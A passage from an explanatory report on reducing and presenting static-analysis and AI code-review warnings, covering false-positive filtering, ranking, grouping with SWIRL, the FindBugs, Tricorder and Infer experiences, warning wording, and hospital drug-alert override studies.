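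The researchers then added conditions to stop the rules from reporting these patterns. The refined rules removed 81.8% of the 500 false positives they had reviewed, but only 15.8% of the findings in the full dataset. Much of the gap arises because many conditions name particular functions the researchers had inspected. The condition for code restricted to authorised users removed 88% of its target cases in the sample and 2.7% of the findings it applied to in the full dataset. A condition based on code structure, which recognises that a program always releases a lock when it finishes, generalised much better, removing 80% in the sample and 49% in the full dataset.

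The refined rules kept 49 of 56 true findings. This is weak evidence about which true findings they might discard, because all 56 came from seven vulnerabilities. CodeQL had missed the other 74 vulnerabilities that its selected rules should have covered.

Because many of the conditions are specific to one project, the researchers also asked coding agents to write them. Each of the 50 tasks started from one false positive that a developer might have rejected. When given the researchers' conditions as templates, OpenAI's Codex wrote a rule that ran and removed the false positive in 28 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 31. Without the templates, each agent succeeded in 14.

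### Scoring, ranking and capping

Scoring ranks the remaining findings by importance so that a cap removes the least important ones. The system in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) has several AI reviewers score their own comments on three questions, including whether the comment is a nitpick. It discards comments that score 4 or below on either of the first two questions, sorts the rest by their score on the third, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Another model then merges comments that several reviewers made and deletes any that only one reviewer made. Finally, validators return to the original code and score the remaining comments again.

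Deleting comments that only one reviewer raised removes many random fabrications, but it can also remove correct comments about defects that are hard to spot. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of finding a bug, at least one will find it 87.5% of the time, but two or more will find it only 50% of the time. Reviewers built on the same model are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a comment is right.

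A system that ranks findings by severity alone will put an unlikely security hole above a near-certain crash. Weighting severity by the probability that the defect is real, as in the break-even rule for showing a warning, avoids this but requires reasonable estimates of both.

Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers rank their own findings well. When a reviewer found the known bug, it was among the first three findings 89% of the time. Many of the models wrote only two or three findings, though, so this figure is weak evidence that a cap of three would hide few bugs. Claude Opus 5 wrote more. Averaged over the two kinds of bug, it had the known bug in first place 42% of the time, in the first three 63%, in the first five 72% and in the first ten 77%. Lowering Opus 5's cap from ten findings to three would therefore hide the known bug in about 14 more of every 100 changes, given that every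 change in the benchmark contained one. The benchmark can't be used to measure how many false comments developers would avoid with the lower cap.

Recall can also depend on whether findings are cut before or after the model reports them. The standard prompt in these tests told models to report only important findings. When the prompt instead asked for a comprehensive list ranked by severity, Claude Opus 4.8's recall in its first five findings rose from 70.0% to 75.5% for bugs caught before the merge and from 46.6% to 52.6% for those caught later. The standard prompt had apparently led the model to leave out real bugs that would have ranked in the first five. Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the change, so a team would need to repeat the comparison when it switches models.

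### Grouping a long list with SWIRL

Grouping lets a developer deal with many similar warnings at once without deleting any beforehand. Most tools group warnings by file or defect type, but two null warnings in the same file may have nothing else in common. *SWIRL* (Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim, 2025) presents a tool that builds the groups from a developer's decisions.

The developer marks a few warnings as interesting or uninteresting. SWIRL then searches for simple rules that cover as many of the uninteresting ones as possible and none of the interesting ones. A rule might cover all warnings in one package of the program, or all those in methods that return a certain type. If the developer highlights a piece of code, such as a call to `getProperty()`, SWIRL can use that in its rules. The developer can inspect everything a rule covers and label the whole group with one click.

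In a test of SWIRL, 14 people, 12 of them graduate students, inspected real warnings from two large Java projects. Each person spent ten minutes with SWIRL and ten with a version that showed warnings one by one. With SWIRL, they named slightly more features that uninteresting warnings had in common (1.53 against 1.35 on average) and reported more confidence in their inspections (3.4 against 2.6 out of 5). They were also slower with SWIRL, and inspected over 20% more warnings with the one-by-one version. The participants used 55 different rules in total, and each used at least one that nobody else did, which suggests that no fixed set of groups would have suited them all.

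In a simulation, SWIRL needed fewer interactions when the user gave feedback on whole groups of warnings instead of single ones. Its rules reached the researchers' target of 80% agreement with the simulated user after an average of 11.8 interactions when the user judged whole rules, compared with 17.8 when the user judged single warnings.

The study did not measure whether participants were right about which warnings to ignore. SWIRL favours broad rules, and a real defect can share a package and a method call with dozens of harmless warnings. A developer who dismisses the whole group without opening each warning will miss that defect.

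## Choosing when and where a developer sees a warning

After filtering its findings, a team has to decide where the remaining warnings will appear. The warning about `getUser(id).email` could appear in the editor while the developer types the line, in the compiler's output a few minutes later, as a comment on the pull request that afternoon, or in a report the next morning. Even if the wording is identical, the developer will be doing something different each time.

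### Four places to show a warning

| Place | What the developer is doing | Cost of switching to the warning | Time available for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Writing code or trying out ideas | Very low, but the code may be unfinished | Seconds |
| Compiler | Building the program to run or test it | Low, though an error stops the build | Under 5% extra build time at Google |
| Pull request | Preparing the change for a reviewer or answering comments | Low while the change is fresh | 5–10 minutes at Google, about 15 at Facebook |
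| Nightly report or dashboard | Usually something unrelated | High, because the developer must recall or learn the code | Hours |

Developers tend to fix defects faster when warnings reach them early. According to Facebook's engineering blog post *Fix Fast* (2021), engineers can fix a defect in minutes if they learn of it in the editor and in hours if they learn of it during review, but a fix can take days once the defect is in production. Some of this difference probably arises because defects that get past the editor, the reviewer and the tests are likely to be harder to fix.

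Late warnings also interrupt other work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) quotes an engineer at the Swedish company WirelessCar who reckoned that switching to another task, even for three minutes, wastes 20 minutes. On that estimate, a warning that takes 10 minutes to check uses 30 minutes of the developer's time. If catching the defect saves two hours, the warning needs a 25% chance of being right to be worth showing, compared with 8% without the interruption.

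The editor is the earliest place to show a warning, but not always the best. A developer who has just typed `getUser(id).email` may be about to add the null check. Google tried editor-based tools and found that they showed results while developers were still experimenting, and that they could not analyse its large codebase fast enough. A single-line check can run as the developer types, but working out whether a `userExists` check in another file protects that line may take minutes. Google's developers also use many different editors, so a check built into one would not reach those who use another.

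Every developer has to build their code, so a compiler check reaches all of them. Google found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it uses errors that stop the build. It therefore limits compiler checks to those that concern correctness, have an easy fix and produce no effective false positives. An error about unreachable code, for example, would get in the way of a developer who had temporarily disabled a block while debugging.

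*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a survey of developers who had hit one of these compiler errors or received a patch for the same problem in checked-in code. The developers considered 74% of the issues flagged by the compiler to be real problems, but only 21% of those in checked-in code. Testing and review have usually caught the errors that matter by the time code is checked in, so the remaining ones are more often harmless. The difference therefore doesn't show that people take the same defect less seriously when they hear about it later.

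Warnings shown in pull requests can come from slower analyses and be less certain. At Google, reviewing a change of more than one line takes over an hour on average, so a result that arrives within ten minutes is still useful to the reviewer. Authors already expect criticism during review, which makes them more receptive to comments on style and readability. The reviewer can also see whether the author has ignored a warning.

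### FindBugs at Google

Google tried three times to get its developers to use FindBugs, a Java analyser. In 2006, it began running the tool every night over the entire codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. It was outside their usual workflow, and they had to pick out new warnings from many old ones.

The small team responsible for FindBugs then started reviewing each night's new warnings by hand and filing bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers joined a company-wide "Fixit" week to work through the backlog, but they fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed. The event gave them no reason to look at FindBugs the following week, and the team could not keep sorting warnings by hand for the whole company.

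The third attempt showed FindBugs warnings as comments in code review, where developers were already looking. Google dropped this in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. As an earlier section described, false positives had damaged developers' confidence. The system also sometimes labelled old warnings as new, and it had trouble handling the volume of code, so results arrived late or out of date.

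Developers could also choose their own settings, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings. If one developer removed every unused import and a teammate had hidden that warning, unused imports soon came back. Some developers stopped using a tool when they noticed colleagues adding the problems it flagged. By 2014, FindBugs was available at Google only as a command-line program. That year, 35 developers used it, 20 of them only once.

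### Tricorder's move into code review

Google's next system, Tricorder, also posts its findings as comments in code review. It runs many analysers on each proposed change, in three stages. The first stage needs only the text of the files, so style checks can report almost immediately. The second uses a list of the parts of the codebase that the change affects. The third runs after the build and gives analysers the fully compiled program. Developers can therefore read the early results while the slower analysers are still running.

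Tricorder has no individual settings. A project can switch on optional analysers, but everyone working on that project sees the same results. Google also removed severity ratings and tried to show only findings that deserved attention. Developers who had hidden bad results began to report them instead, and Google learned from these reports that its C++ style checker was also running on Objective-C files.

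In 2015, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues reported in *Tricorder* that the system of that name processed an average of 31,000 versions of proposed changes a day and produced 93,000 findings. Each day, reviewers clicked a button 716 times to ask a change's author to fix a problem, and developers marked 48 findings as not useful. By January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers were asking for more than 5,000 fixes, authors were applying about 3,000 of the tool's ready-made fixes, and developers were marking 250 findings as not useful.

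Requests for fixes grew sevenfold while the number of changes grew by about 60%, though part of the increase in requests may be because the number of analysers grew from about 30 to 146. The 716 daily requests equal less than 1% of the 93,000 findings, but this percentage understates how often developers responded to findings they saw. Most findings were on unchanged lines, where developers did not see them by default, and many authors fixed problems before a reviewer could ask.

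Google's earlier attempt to show FindBugs warnings in code review failed, so putting warnings there is not enough to make developers act on them. Tricorder also showed warnings in code review, but it had stricter limits on false positives, faster results, shared settings and checks written by teams across the company. Google changed all of these together, so we can't tell from its experience how much each one contributed to Tricorder's success.

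### Infer at Facebook

Facebook's experience with Infer comes closer to isolating the effect of timing, because the company tried the same analysis in two places. Infer looks for defects such as null dereferences, including ones whose cause is several function calls away. Facebook first ran it every night on the whole codebase of its Android app. The Infer team examined the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the issues.

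The team then had Infer comment on code changes during review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false-positive rate stayed the same.

One explanation Facebook's developers gave was that a report about old code made them stop thinking about their current problem and reconstruct an old one, whereas during review they already had the relevant code in mind. The other was that the nightly reports were hard to send to the right person. Whoever wrote the code might have left the company, and even a developer who knew that part of the app might have no current reason to work on it.

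The small number of nightly reports does not explain the gap. If developers had fixed none of 25 reports, the true fix rate could plausibly have been as high as 11%, but not 70%. However, the comparison does not control for several other things that changed along with the timing:

- The nightly run listed defects that were already in the app, some of which may have been there for years without causing trouble. The review comments were about new ones.
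- The Infer team had to guess who should receive a nightly report, while a review comment went to the person making the change.
- A colleague was about to read the change and could see Infer's comment.
- Fixing a defect in a change that is still under review is less work than opening a new change, testing it and finding someone to approve it.

A team that can move its warnings into review gets all of these advantages and may not care which one matters most. A team whose analysis takes all night has more reason to care. It could send each developer a morning report of only the defects they introduced the previous day. Those warnings would still be new and relevant, but they would arrive after the review, and Facebook's figures don't show how much of the improvement would remain.

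The kind of defect matters too. In the year to March 2018, developers fixed only about half of the concurrency errors that Infer reported during review. These errors arise when two parts of a program use the same data at once. Developers said they still valued the reports because these errors are hard to debug.

Reports on the whole codebase can work for people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security engineers use a dashboard to review results from Zoncolan, a separate tool that searches over 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. Zoncolan also checks new changes. It posts very reliable types of warning as comments on the change, sends less certain types to the security engineer on call, and leaves the rest for the full scan. Over six months, the checks on new changes prevented 211 severe security issues and the full scans found another 122. Facebook counts close to 80% of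 Zoncolan's reports as acted on, but a report from a full scan can count even if a security engineer only asked another team to look into the problem.

### Showing warnings only on changed lines

Tricorder shows most warnings only on lines the author has changed. This keeps comments relevant to the review and avoids the FindBugs dashboard's problem of mixing old and new warnings. Some analysers are exempt, including the one for unused variables, because deleting the code that uses a variable can leave a useless declaration on an unchanged line.

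Infer uses the safer method described earlier. It compares the findings from before and after a change and reports new ones wherever they appear. It matches findings by defect type and the parts of the message that do not depend on location, so moving a function to another file should not make its old defects look new.

Both approaches leave existing defects unseen. Many of these may be harmless, as Google's survey suggests, but they can become harmful without anyone editing them. Suppose a company has never deleted a user record, and its code contains hundreds of lines like `getUser(id).email`. If the company starts deleting user records, any of those lines could cause a crash. A tool that shows warnings only on changed lines won't flag them, because none of them has changed.

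Google fixes all instances of some old defects before it turns a check into a compiler error. The team behind Error Prone, its compiler-based checker for Java, runs the new check over the whole codebase and generates fixes automatically. Another tool splits the fixes into small changes, tests them and sends each one to the team that owns the code. Once every team has approved its fixes, the Error Prone team enables the error. In a survey of developers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy. This approach works only if a program can write the fix, so it would not help with a line where someone must decide what should happen when a user is missing.

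Warnings on new code may also lead developers to clean up old code. After Tricorder began flagging an unnecessary call in C++ programs, the number of such calls in the whole codebase fell. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this to developers learning to recognise the pattern and fixing it elsewhere. For checks that required more complicated fixes, the number of old problems typically stopped growing but did not fall.

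### An AI review at once or on request

An AI reviewer can comment before anyone has looked at a pull request or wait until someone asks it a question. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues compared the two approaches in a field experiment with ten participants at WirelessCar, most of them software engineers. Each person reviewed the same two pull requests from the company's code, one with each version of an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers varied which version went with which pull request. Four of the participants belonged to the team that owned the code.

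In the AI-led version, the assistant began with a summary of the change and a list of possible problems, and the reviewer could then ask questions. In the on-request version, it responded only when the reviewer asked a question. Both versions could search the change, the rest of the code and the ticket that explained why the change was needed.

Participants generally preferred the AI-led version. They found it especially useful for large pull requests and unfamiliar code, and one said he would let it do most of the work on small, low-risk changes. Some preferred the on-request version when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review. These preferences conflict when a change is both unfamiliar and risky, because the reviewer most needs an explanation when letting the AI lead could do the most harm. One participant worried about focusing on the AI's suggestions and missing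 something else, and proposed looking for issues unaided before asking the assistant for more.

The study recorded participants' preferences, not how many defects they found or how long they took. Both pull requests were moderately sized, so the preference for AI-led review of large ones is partly a prediction. The two versions also differed in ways other than timing. The researchers encouraged people using the on-request version to ask specific questions rather than request an overall summary, and only the AI-led version had a component for reviewing the whole change. Participants may have just wanted a summary, and might have been equally happy with one they could request.

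Speed mattered in both versions. One participant said he would not use the assistant if it took minutes to respond. A review that starts automatically when the author opens the pull request can take several minutes without keeping anyone waiting, as long as it finishes before the human reviewer begins.

### Reviewing before the pull request

Another WirelessCar participant thought the AI-led version would be more useful to authors before they submitted a change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* supports this idea. It is based on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 developers at one large company in 2026. Developers rated shifting review work to authors and tools, for example through a check before submission, among the most helpful ways to cope with the growing volume of AI-written code. The paper recommends requiring authors to revise their changes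 with an AI reviewer before submitting them.

Reviewers have reason to want this. In the survey, 31% said that at least half the time they found problems the author should have caught. Almost half (49%) said that authors were more often unable to explain a change since AI began helping to write code, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described colleagues who submit whatever their coding agent produces and expect other people to check it.

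Using AI to review code does not seem to have solved the problem of volume. Most respondents who used it said it made their reviews better and faster, but as a group they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than other developers did. This may be because developers with the most to review are the most likely to use AI.

The case for checking earlier still rests on developers' opinions, because the study did not measure whether it reduced defects or reviewers' workload. Checking earlier should save reviewers time, because the author can deal with simple mistakes and false alarms before anyone else sees them. But the reviewer will no longer know which warnings the author dismissed, unless the tool records them in the pull request. An author who does not understand the AI-written code will also find it hard to judge an AI reviewer's comments on it, and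 may pass them back to the coding agent.

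## Writing the warning

Wherever a warning appears, its text should let the developer decide what to do without repeating the tool's analysis. Suppose a tool reports the line containing `getUser(id).email` like this:

> Line 42: NULL_DEREF. Possible null pointer dereference. Severity: HIGH.

The developer now knows the line and the general kind of fault, but not which value might be null, how that could happen or whether it would matter. A full warning has six parts, each answering a different question.

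| Part | Question it answers | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where do I look? | Line 42, at `.email` |
| Fault | What is wrong? | `getUser(id)` can return null, and the code reads `.email` from it |
| Path | How could that happen? | `getUser` returns null if no user has the id, and nothing checks for this before line 42 |
| Consequence | Why does it matter? | The request crashes |
| Severity | How bad would it be? | One customer gets no receipt |
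| Proposed repair | What could I change? | Handle the missing user before reading the address |

Most of the evidence for including these parts comes from developers' complaints and from watching people struggle with poor messages. Experiments that add one part and measure its effect would be more convincing.

### What developers find missing

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers: 16 from one large company and 4 graduate students with industry experience. Most also used an analyser during the interview while describing what they were doing. Nineteen said that many tools don't give them enough information to work out what the problem is, why it is a problem and what they should do instead. One got a warning against raising a "string exception" and couldn't tell from it why that was bad. Fourteen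 complained about how tools present their output, and some thought better presentation would make false positives and long lists of warnings less of a burden. The researchers acknowledge that their introduction to each session may have hinted at the answers they expected.

In *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities*, Smith, Nguyen Quang Do and Murphy-Hill (2020) examined four security analysers: Find Security Bugs for Java, RIPS for PHP, Flawfinder for C and C++, and a commercial tool whose maker required anonymity. Two of the researchers each spent about a working day with each tool. They tried to fix as many of the reported vulnerabilities as they could, then checked the interface for problems, using a list of 17 kinds of information that developers need. Separately, 12 developers each used two of the tools, for about 20 minutes per tool, and thought aloud as they tried to fix warnings.

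The researchers found 194 usability problems themselves and identified another 140 from the developers' sessions. Of the first group, 96 involved missing or buried information. All four tools lacked some of the information developers need to fix a vulnerability, such as code examples, definitions of unfamiliar terms or the trade-offs between possible fixes. A list of information needs draws attention to missing information, so it may have inflated the count of 96. But nearly all the developers had the same trouble when they were just trying to fix warnings. They called the information on fixes "generic", "short" and "not helpful and too complicated".

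These failings were common. In *A Large-scale Study of Usability Criteria addressed by Static Analysis Tools*, Nachtigall, Schlichtig and Bodden (2022) assessed 46 tools, most of them non-proprietary, against 36 criteria from the research literature. More than half had poor warning messages, and about three-quarters offered hardly any help fixing the defect. Only 14 had a concrete way to handle false positives, according to a summary of the study in *Quieting the Static* (2023).

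### Location and fault

Better wording helps only if developers read it. Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, tracked the eyes of 56 software engineering students as they tried to fix ten compiler errors in a Java library, with up to five minutes for each. Unlike static warnings, compiler errors are never false alarms, but the reader still has to work out the cause from the message.

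The students did read the messages. Depending on the error, 13–25% of their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) fell on areas displaying error messages, and 65–80% fell on the code. Fixations tend to last longer on harder text. They averaged 419 milliseconds on messages and 394 on code, compared with 275 in earlier research on people silently reading English prose. Barik and colleagues suggest that messages may be hard to read because they mix English with code, or because readers must keep switching between the message and the program.

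Students who returned to a message more often were less likely to fix the error correctly, although this explained only a modest part of the variation (R² = 0.16). The researchers treat returning as a sign that the message is hard to read, but it could also mean that the fault is hard to find, even if the message is good.

An accurate message can still point to the wrong place. In one task, Barik and colleagues deleted the method `isEmpty` from a parent class, and the compiler reported that two child classes lacked it. Forty-nine students wrongly added the method to the children, and only one restored it in the parent. The researchers think a message that named the parent might have led more students to the right answer, but they did not test this. A compiler would also need extra information, such as the recent edits, to identify the right class.

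A null warning has a similar problem, because the crash happens at `.email` but the fault may lie in `getUser` or in the code that supplied a bad id. The warning should mark the line that would crash and show where the null originates.

The security tools also had simpler faults. RIPS reported an error on line 304 of a file that had 155 lines. When one line had several vulnerabilities, Find Security Bugs drew their icons on top of each other, so they looked like one. RIPS, Flawfinder and the web version of the commercial tool displayed code that developers could not edit, so participants had to switch between the results and their editor, which they found slow and disorienting.

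*Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors* (2019) cites a guideline from earlier research that a message in the editor should be close to the source of the error. But closeness alone isn't enough. In the eye-tracking study, the error popup beside the code received at most 2% of fixations, while the list of problems at the bottom of the screen received 9–19%. The popup appeared only when someone hovered over an icon, and it could cover the code the reader needed to see.

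The first rewrite of the null warning replaces the rule's code name and the general description with the particular fault:

> Line 42: `getUser(id)` can return null, and this line reads `.email` from the result.

The developer no longer has to look up `NULL_DEREF` or guess which value on the line might be null. The code name can go in a link for anyone who wants to read about the rule or switch it off.

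### Path and consequence

The rewritten message is clear, but it gives the developer no reason to believe it. *How should compilers explain problems to developers?* (Barik, Ford and colleagues, 2018) treats error messages as arguments. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which an argument has a claim, evidence, and a reason why the evidence supports the claim. For `getUser(id).email`, the claim is that the line can crash. The evidence is a `return null` inside `getUser`, and the reason is that no code between that return and the use of `.email` rules out a null.

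In one study, 68 professional developers compared pairs of error messages. When neither message offered a fix, they significantly preferred the one with the better argument, but they would accept a poorly argued message if it offered a fix. The study also found that explanations of compiler errors on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, tended to take one of three forms: a fix, a simple argument, or a longer argument with additional evidence. The comparison measured only which messages developers preferred, and those messages may not lead to better repairs.

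Including the path in a static warning also lets a developer who knows about `userExists` quickly reject a false alarm. If the warning contained only the words "possible null pointer dereference", they would first have to work out why the tool issued it.

A path can be too long to use. RIPS graphs the functions that call each other, but it includes every place that calls a function on the path, so the graph soon becomes crowded. If those places span more than 50 files, RIPS draws no graph. Find Security Bugs lists the steps as links, but some entries appeared twice and others led nowhere. Barik and colleagues consider scan-build, which displays the steps beside the lines they refer to, a promising alternative. For a path through many functions, a tool could show the source of the null, the line that would crash and the branches that matter, and hide the rest until the developer asks for it.

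Stating the consequence matters most when the reader doesn't already know the defect. An experienced programmer knows what a null dereference does, but may have no idea why a certain encryption setting is dangerous. For some vulnerabilities, RIPS can generate an example attack that shows the danger directly. But a tool should claim only what it can establish. It may be able to show that a request would crash, but whether a customer would notice depends on things outside the code.

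The second rewrite adds the path and the consequence:

> Line 42 reads `.email` from the result of `getUser(id)`, which returns null when no user has the given id (users file, line 88). Nothing in this function rules that out, and the request would crash if it happened.

The developer can now open line 88 and verify the claim. The words "in this function" also show where the analysis stopped, so a developer who put the check in a calling function knows why the tool missed it.

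### Length and AI-written explanations

The warning is now more than four times as long as the original, and longer messages do not reliably help. *Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors* describes conflicting results from studies of novice programmers. In one study, enhanced messages helped them repair errors. Others found no significant benefit from additional information, or found that placement and structure mattered more. Wilson (2021), in *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful*, lists ten recommendations from a large review of this research. They include providing context, examples and hints, but also reducing the reader's mental effort. It is hard to do all of these in one message.

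Smith and colleagues likewise warn that putting everything in the message could make the part a developer needs hard to find. A tool can avoid this by showing the first sentence and revealing the rest on request. One developer in the 2013 interviews wanted the editor to move the surrounding lines of code apart and show the explanation between them, which would keep the code visible.

A language model can write an explanation that uses the names in the developer's own code and suits the reader's experience. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) says that model-written explanations of programming errors should be readable, lead to a useful next step, and contain enough information for a repair without disrupting the user's work. It adds that a clearer message does not always lead to a successful repair. *Not the Silver Bullet* (2024) tested AI-enhanced error messages on debugging tasks in lab sessions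 and found them "ineffective in practice". Newer models may write better explanations, but people still have to read them and find the cause in the code.

A static warning may also be false, and a model asked to explain a false one may persuasively describe a defect that does not exist. Jin and Chen's models often cited supposed flaws in correct programs. It would be safer for the analyser to supply the path and the model to put it into words, with a line number for each step. An AI reviewer that explains an accept-or-reject verdict often has no such path.

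### Severity and certainty

The original warning ended with "Severity: HIGH". That label might mean that the defect would do serious harm if it were real (high severity) or that the tool is almost sure it is real (high certainty). A defect can have high severity and low certainty, or the reverse.

Suppose a tool reports a security hole that would let an attacker download the whole customer database, but the hole has only a 2% chance of being real. It also reports the crash at `getUser(id).email`, which is 90% likely to be real but would affect one request at a time. If each warning gets a single label based only on severity, the database warning is HIGH. A developer who checks ten such warnings has an 82% chance of finding that all ten are false, and may reasonably stop taking HIGH seriously. If the label combines severity and certainty, both warnings might be MEDIUM, and the developer can't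 tell from the label that the first is severe but unlikely and the second is likely but minor.

The developer can repair the crash in a minute or two, but someone who understands the access rules has to check whether the possible security hole is real. If a leak would take the company 1,000 hours of work to deal with, even a 2% chance of one justifies up to 20 hours of checking. A ranked list can combine severity with probability, but a developer who opens a warning needs to see them separately.

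Separate marks also need scales that people can understand. Find Security Bugs groups its findings by severity and then by certainty, but an individual report might contain the number 18 without showing whether that was high or low. The scales in Find Security Bugs or the commercial tool confused five of the 12 developers in the 2020 study. FindBugs uses red, yellow and green for severity, but a couple of the developers in the 2013 interviews suggested shades of one colour instead, with darker shades for more urgent defects. If colour shows severity, certainty should be shown in another way, such as with a few words.

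Confidence labels should be based on evidence. A tool that keeps records could show that 8 of the last 10 warnings from a rule were real, which is more informative than "medium confidence". But that figure describes the rule's past warnings, and the current one may be easier or harder to get right.

### Proposed repairs

A proposed repair saves the developer from devising one and can make the fault easier to understand. In interviews by Johnson and colleagues, the difficulty developers mentioned most often was missing or badly designed quick fixes, which are repairs that a tool can apply automatically. The interviewers asked about quick fixes only if a developer had called them useful, wanted more help from the tool or did not know how to fix a defect, so the interviews probably overstate the demand. One developer preferred to have no quick fixes.

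Other developers wanted automated fixes but had doubts. One had needed to repair automated changes by hand, and another worried that a fix would alter what his program did. Most of those who suggested a design wanted to preview the change before applying it, for example with the old and new code side by side. One proposed letting developers apply the whole fix, apply none of it, or go through it step by step.

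An example from the eye-tracking study shows why developers need to be able to check a repair. The researchers had misspelled the method name `subList` as `sublist`. The `@Override` annotation above it declared that the method replaced one from an ancestor class, but no ancestor had a method named `sublist`, so the compiler reported an error. One repair in the editor's popup was to remove the annotation, which would clear the error but leave the misspelling.

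Of 55 students, 47 got this wrong, either by removing the annotation or by adding a new `sublist` method to the parent class. Only two corrected the spelling. The study had no comparison group without the popup, so some of the 47 might have made the same mistake unaided. But they needed to find `subList` two levels up in the class hierarchy to see that the proposed repair was wrong, and neither the message nor the popup showed that method. Developers who accept a weak argument when it comes with a fix, as in the preference study, may not look for what the argument leaves out.

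A suggested repair should therefore be small enough that the developer can read it, and everything needed to judge it, beside the warning. A null check on line 42 is small enough. Changing `getUser` to raise an error would affect every function that calls it, and the developer can't check them all in a preview of a few lines, so the tool could describe that option in words and leave the developer to make the change. Some warnings have no standard repair. For example, FindBugs warns about two methods whose names differ only in capitalisation, and only the developer can decide what to call them.

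Generic examples are harder to check than repairs written for the developer's own code. Find Security Bugs offered a repair for only 3 of the 21 kinds of defect in the test program, and otherwise showed fixed examples. In one case, the developer's code decrypted data while the example encrypted it, with different variable names and a different encryption method. The developer had to adapt the example to their own code before judging whether it would work.

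The third rewrite separates severity from certainty and adds a repair:

> Line 42: `getUser(id)` can return null, and this line reads `.email` from the result.
>
> `getUser` returns null when no user has the given id (users file, line 88). Nothing in this function rules that out, so the request would crash.
>
> Severity: medium (one request fails). Certainty: moderate (the tool did not check this function's callers).
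>
> Proposed repair:

```diff
- sendReceipt(getUser(id).email)
+ user = getUser(id)
+ if (user == null) return notFound()
+ sendReceipt(user.email)
```

The developer can now judge how urgent the warning is and how much to trust it, and can read the whole repair without opening another file. The preview also shows that the repaired program will return a "not found" response when a user is missing, so the developer can decide whether to accept that behavior. It may be right for a web request, but not for a one-off script that should stop instead.

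## Deciding which alerts interrupt or block, with evidence from hospitals

Even a well-written warning has no effect if nobody reads it, so a team must also decide how hard each warning should be to ignore. The warning about `getUser(id).email` could appear beside the line, require a click before the developer continues, or block the merge until the code changes. Hospitals have faced the same choice for more than two decades with clinical decision support, software that checks a clinician's decisions against the patient's record. It warns of problems such as a new drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes.

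### Three levels of force

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, distinguishes interruptive alerts, which require a response, from passive alerts, which appear without requiring one. A hard stop also prevents the action until a condition is met.

| Level | In a hospital | In software |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | A note beside the drug order | A comment beside a line in the pull request |
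| Interrupting alert | A pop-up that the clinician must accept or override | A prompt that the developer must answer before merging |
| Hard stop | An order that cannot go through until the clinician changes it or gets approval | A compiler error, or a failed check that blocks the merge |

How hard an alert is to get past matters more than how it looks. If any developer can unblock a merge with one click, the block only interrupts. An inline comment also interrupts if the project requires someone to resolve every thread before merging.

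Of the 69 hospital studies, 56 used interrupting alerts. Among the non-randomised studies, 38 of the 43 with interrupting alerts found an improvement in prescribing, as did all four with passive alerts. This is weak evidence that interruption is unnecessary, because four studies are very few and none of the randomised trials tested a passive alert. The 56 non-randomised studies were also weak, as only 12 of them allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing.

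### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but large single-hospital studies give similar figures. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

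Prescribers often override even alerts about the most serious drug interactions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital had classed as "very severe", and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them.

### Why an override is not necessarily a mistake

A doctor may override a drug interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or because the alternatives are worse. Researchers must check the patient's record and judge each override against guidelines to tell these cases from careless ones.

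*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, most of which assessed whether the overrides were appropriate. The share that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so the wide range for drug interactions probably comes from differences in the studies' alerts, patients and criteria.

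In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2017), Nanji, Seger and colleagues studied several kinds of alert in one hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts, and about 60% of these overrides were appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*. That is roughly 440 justified overrides and 290 unjustified ones per 1,000 alerts, so the hospital was showing too many useless alerts and its clinicians were also dismissing useful ones. The average hides a serious problem with alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, for which only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate.

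In the study of very severe alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Some of the needless alerts came from a rule that checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, and others from rules that did not use the patient's test results. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned a risk the doctor was already managing. But the doctor had not acted in any of the cases that did justify action.

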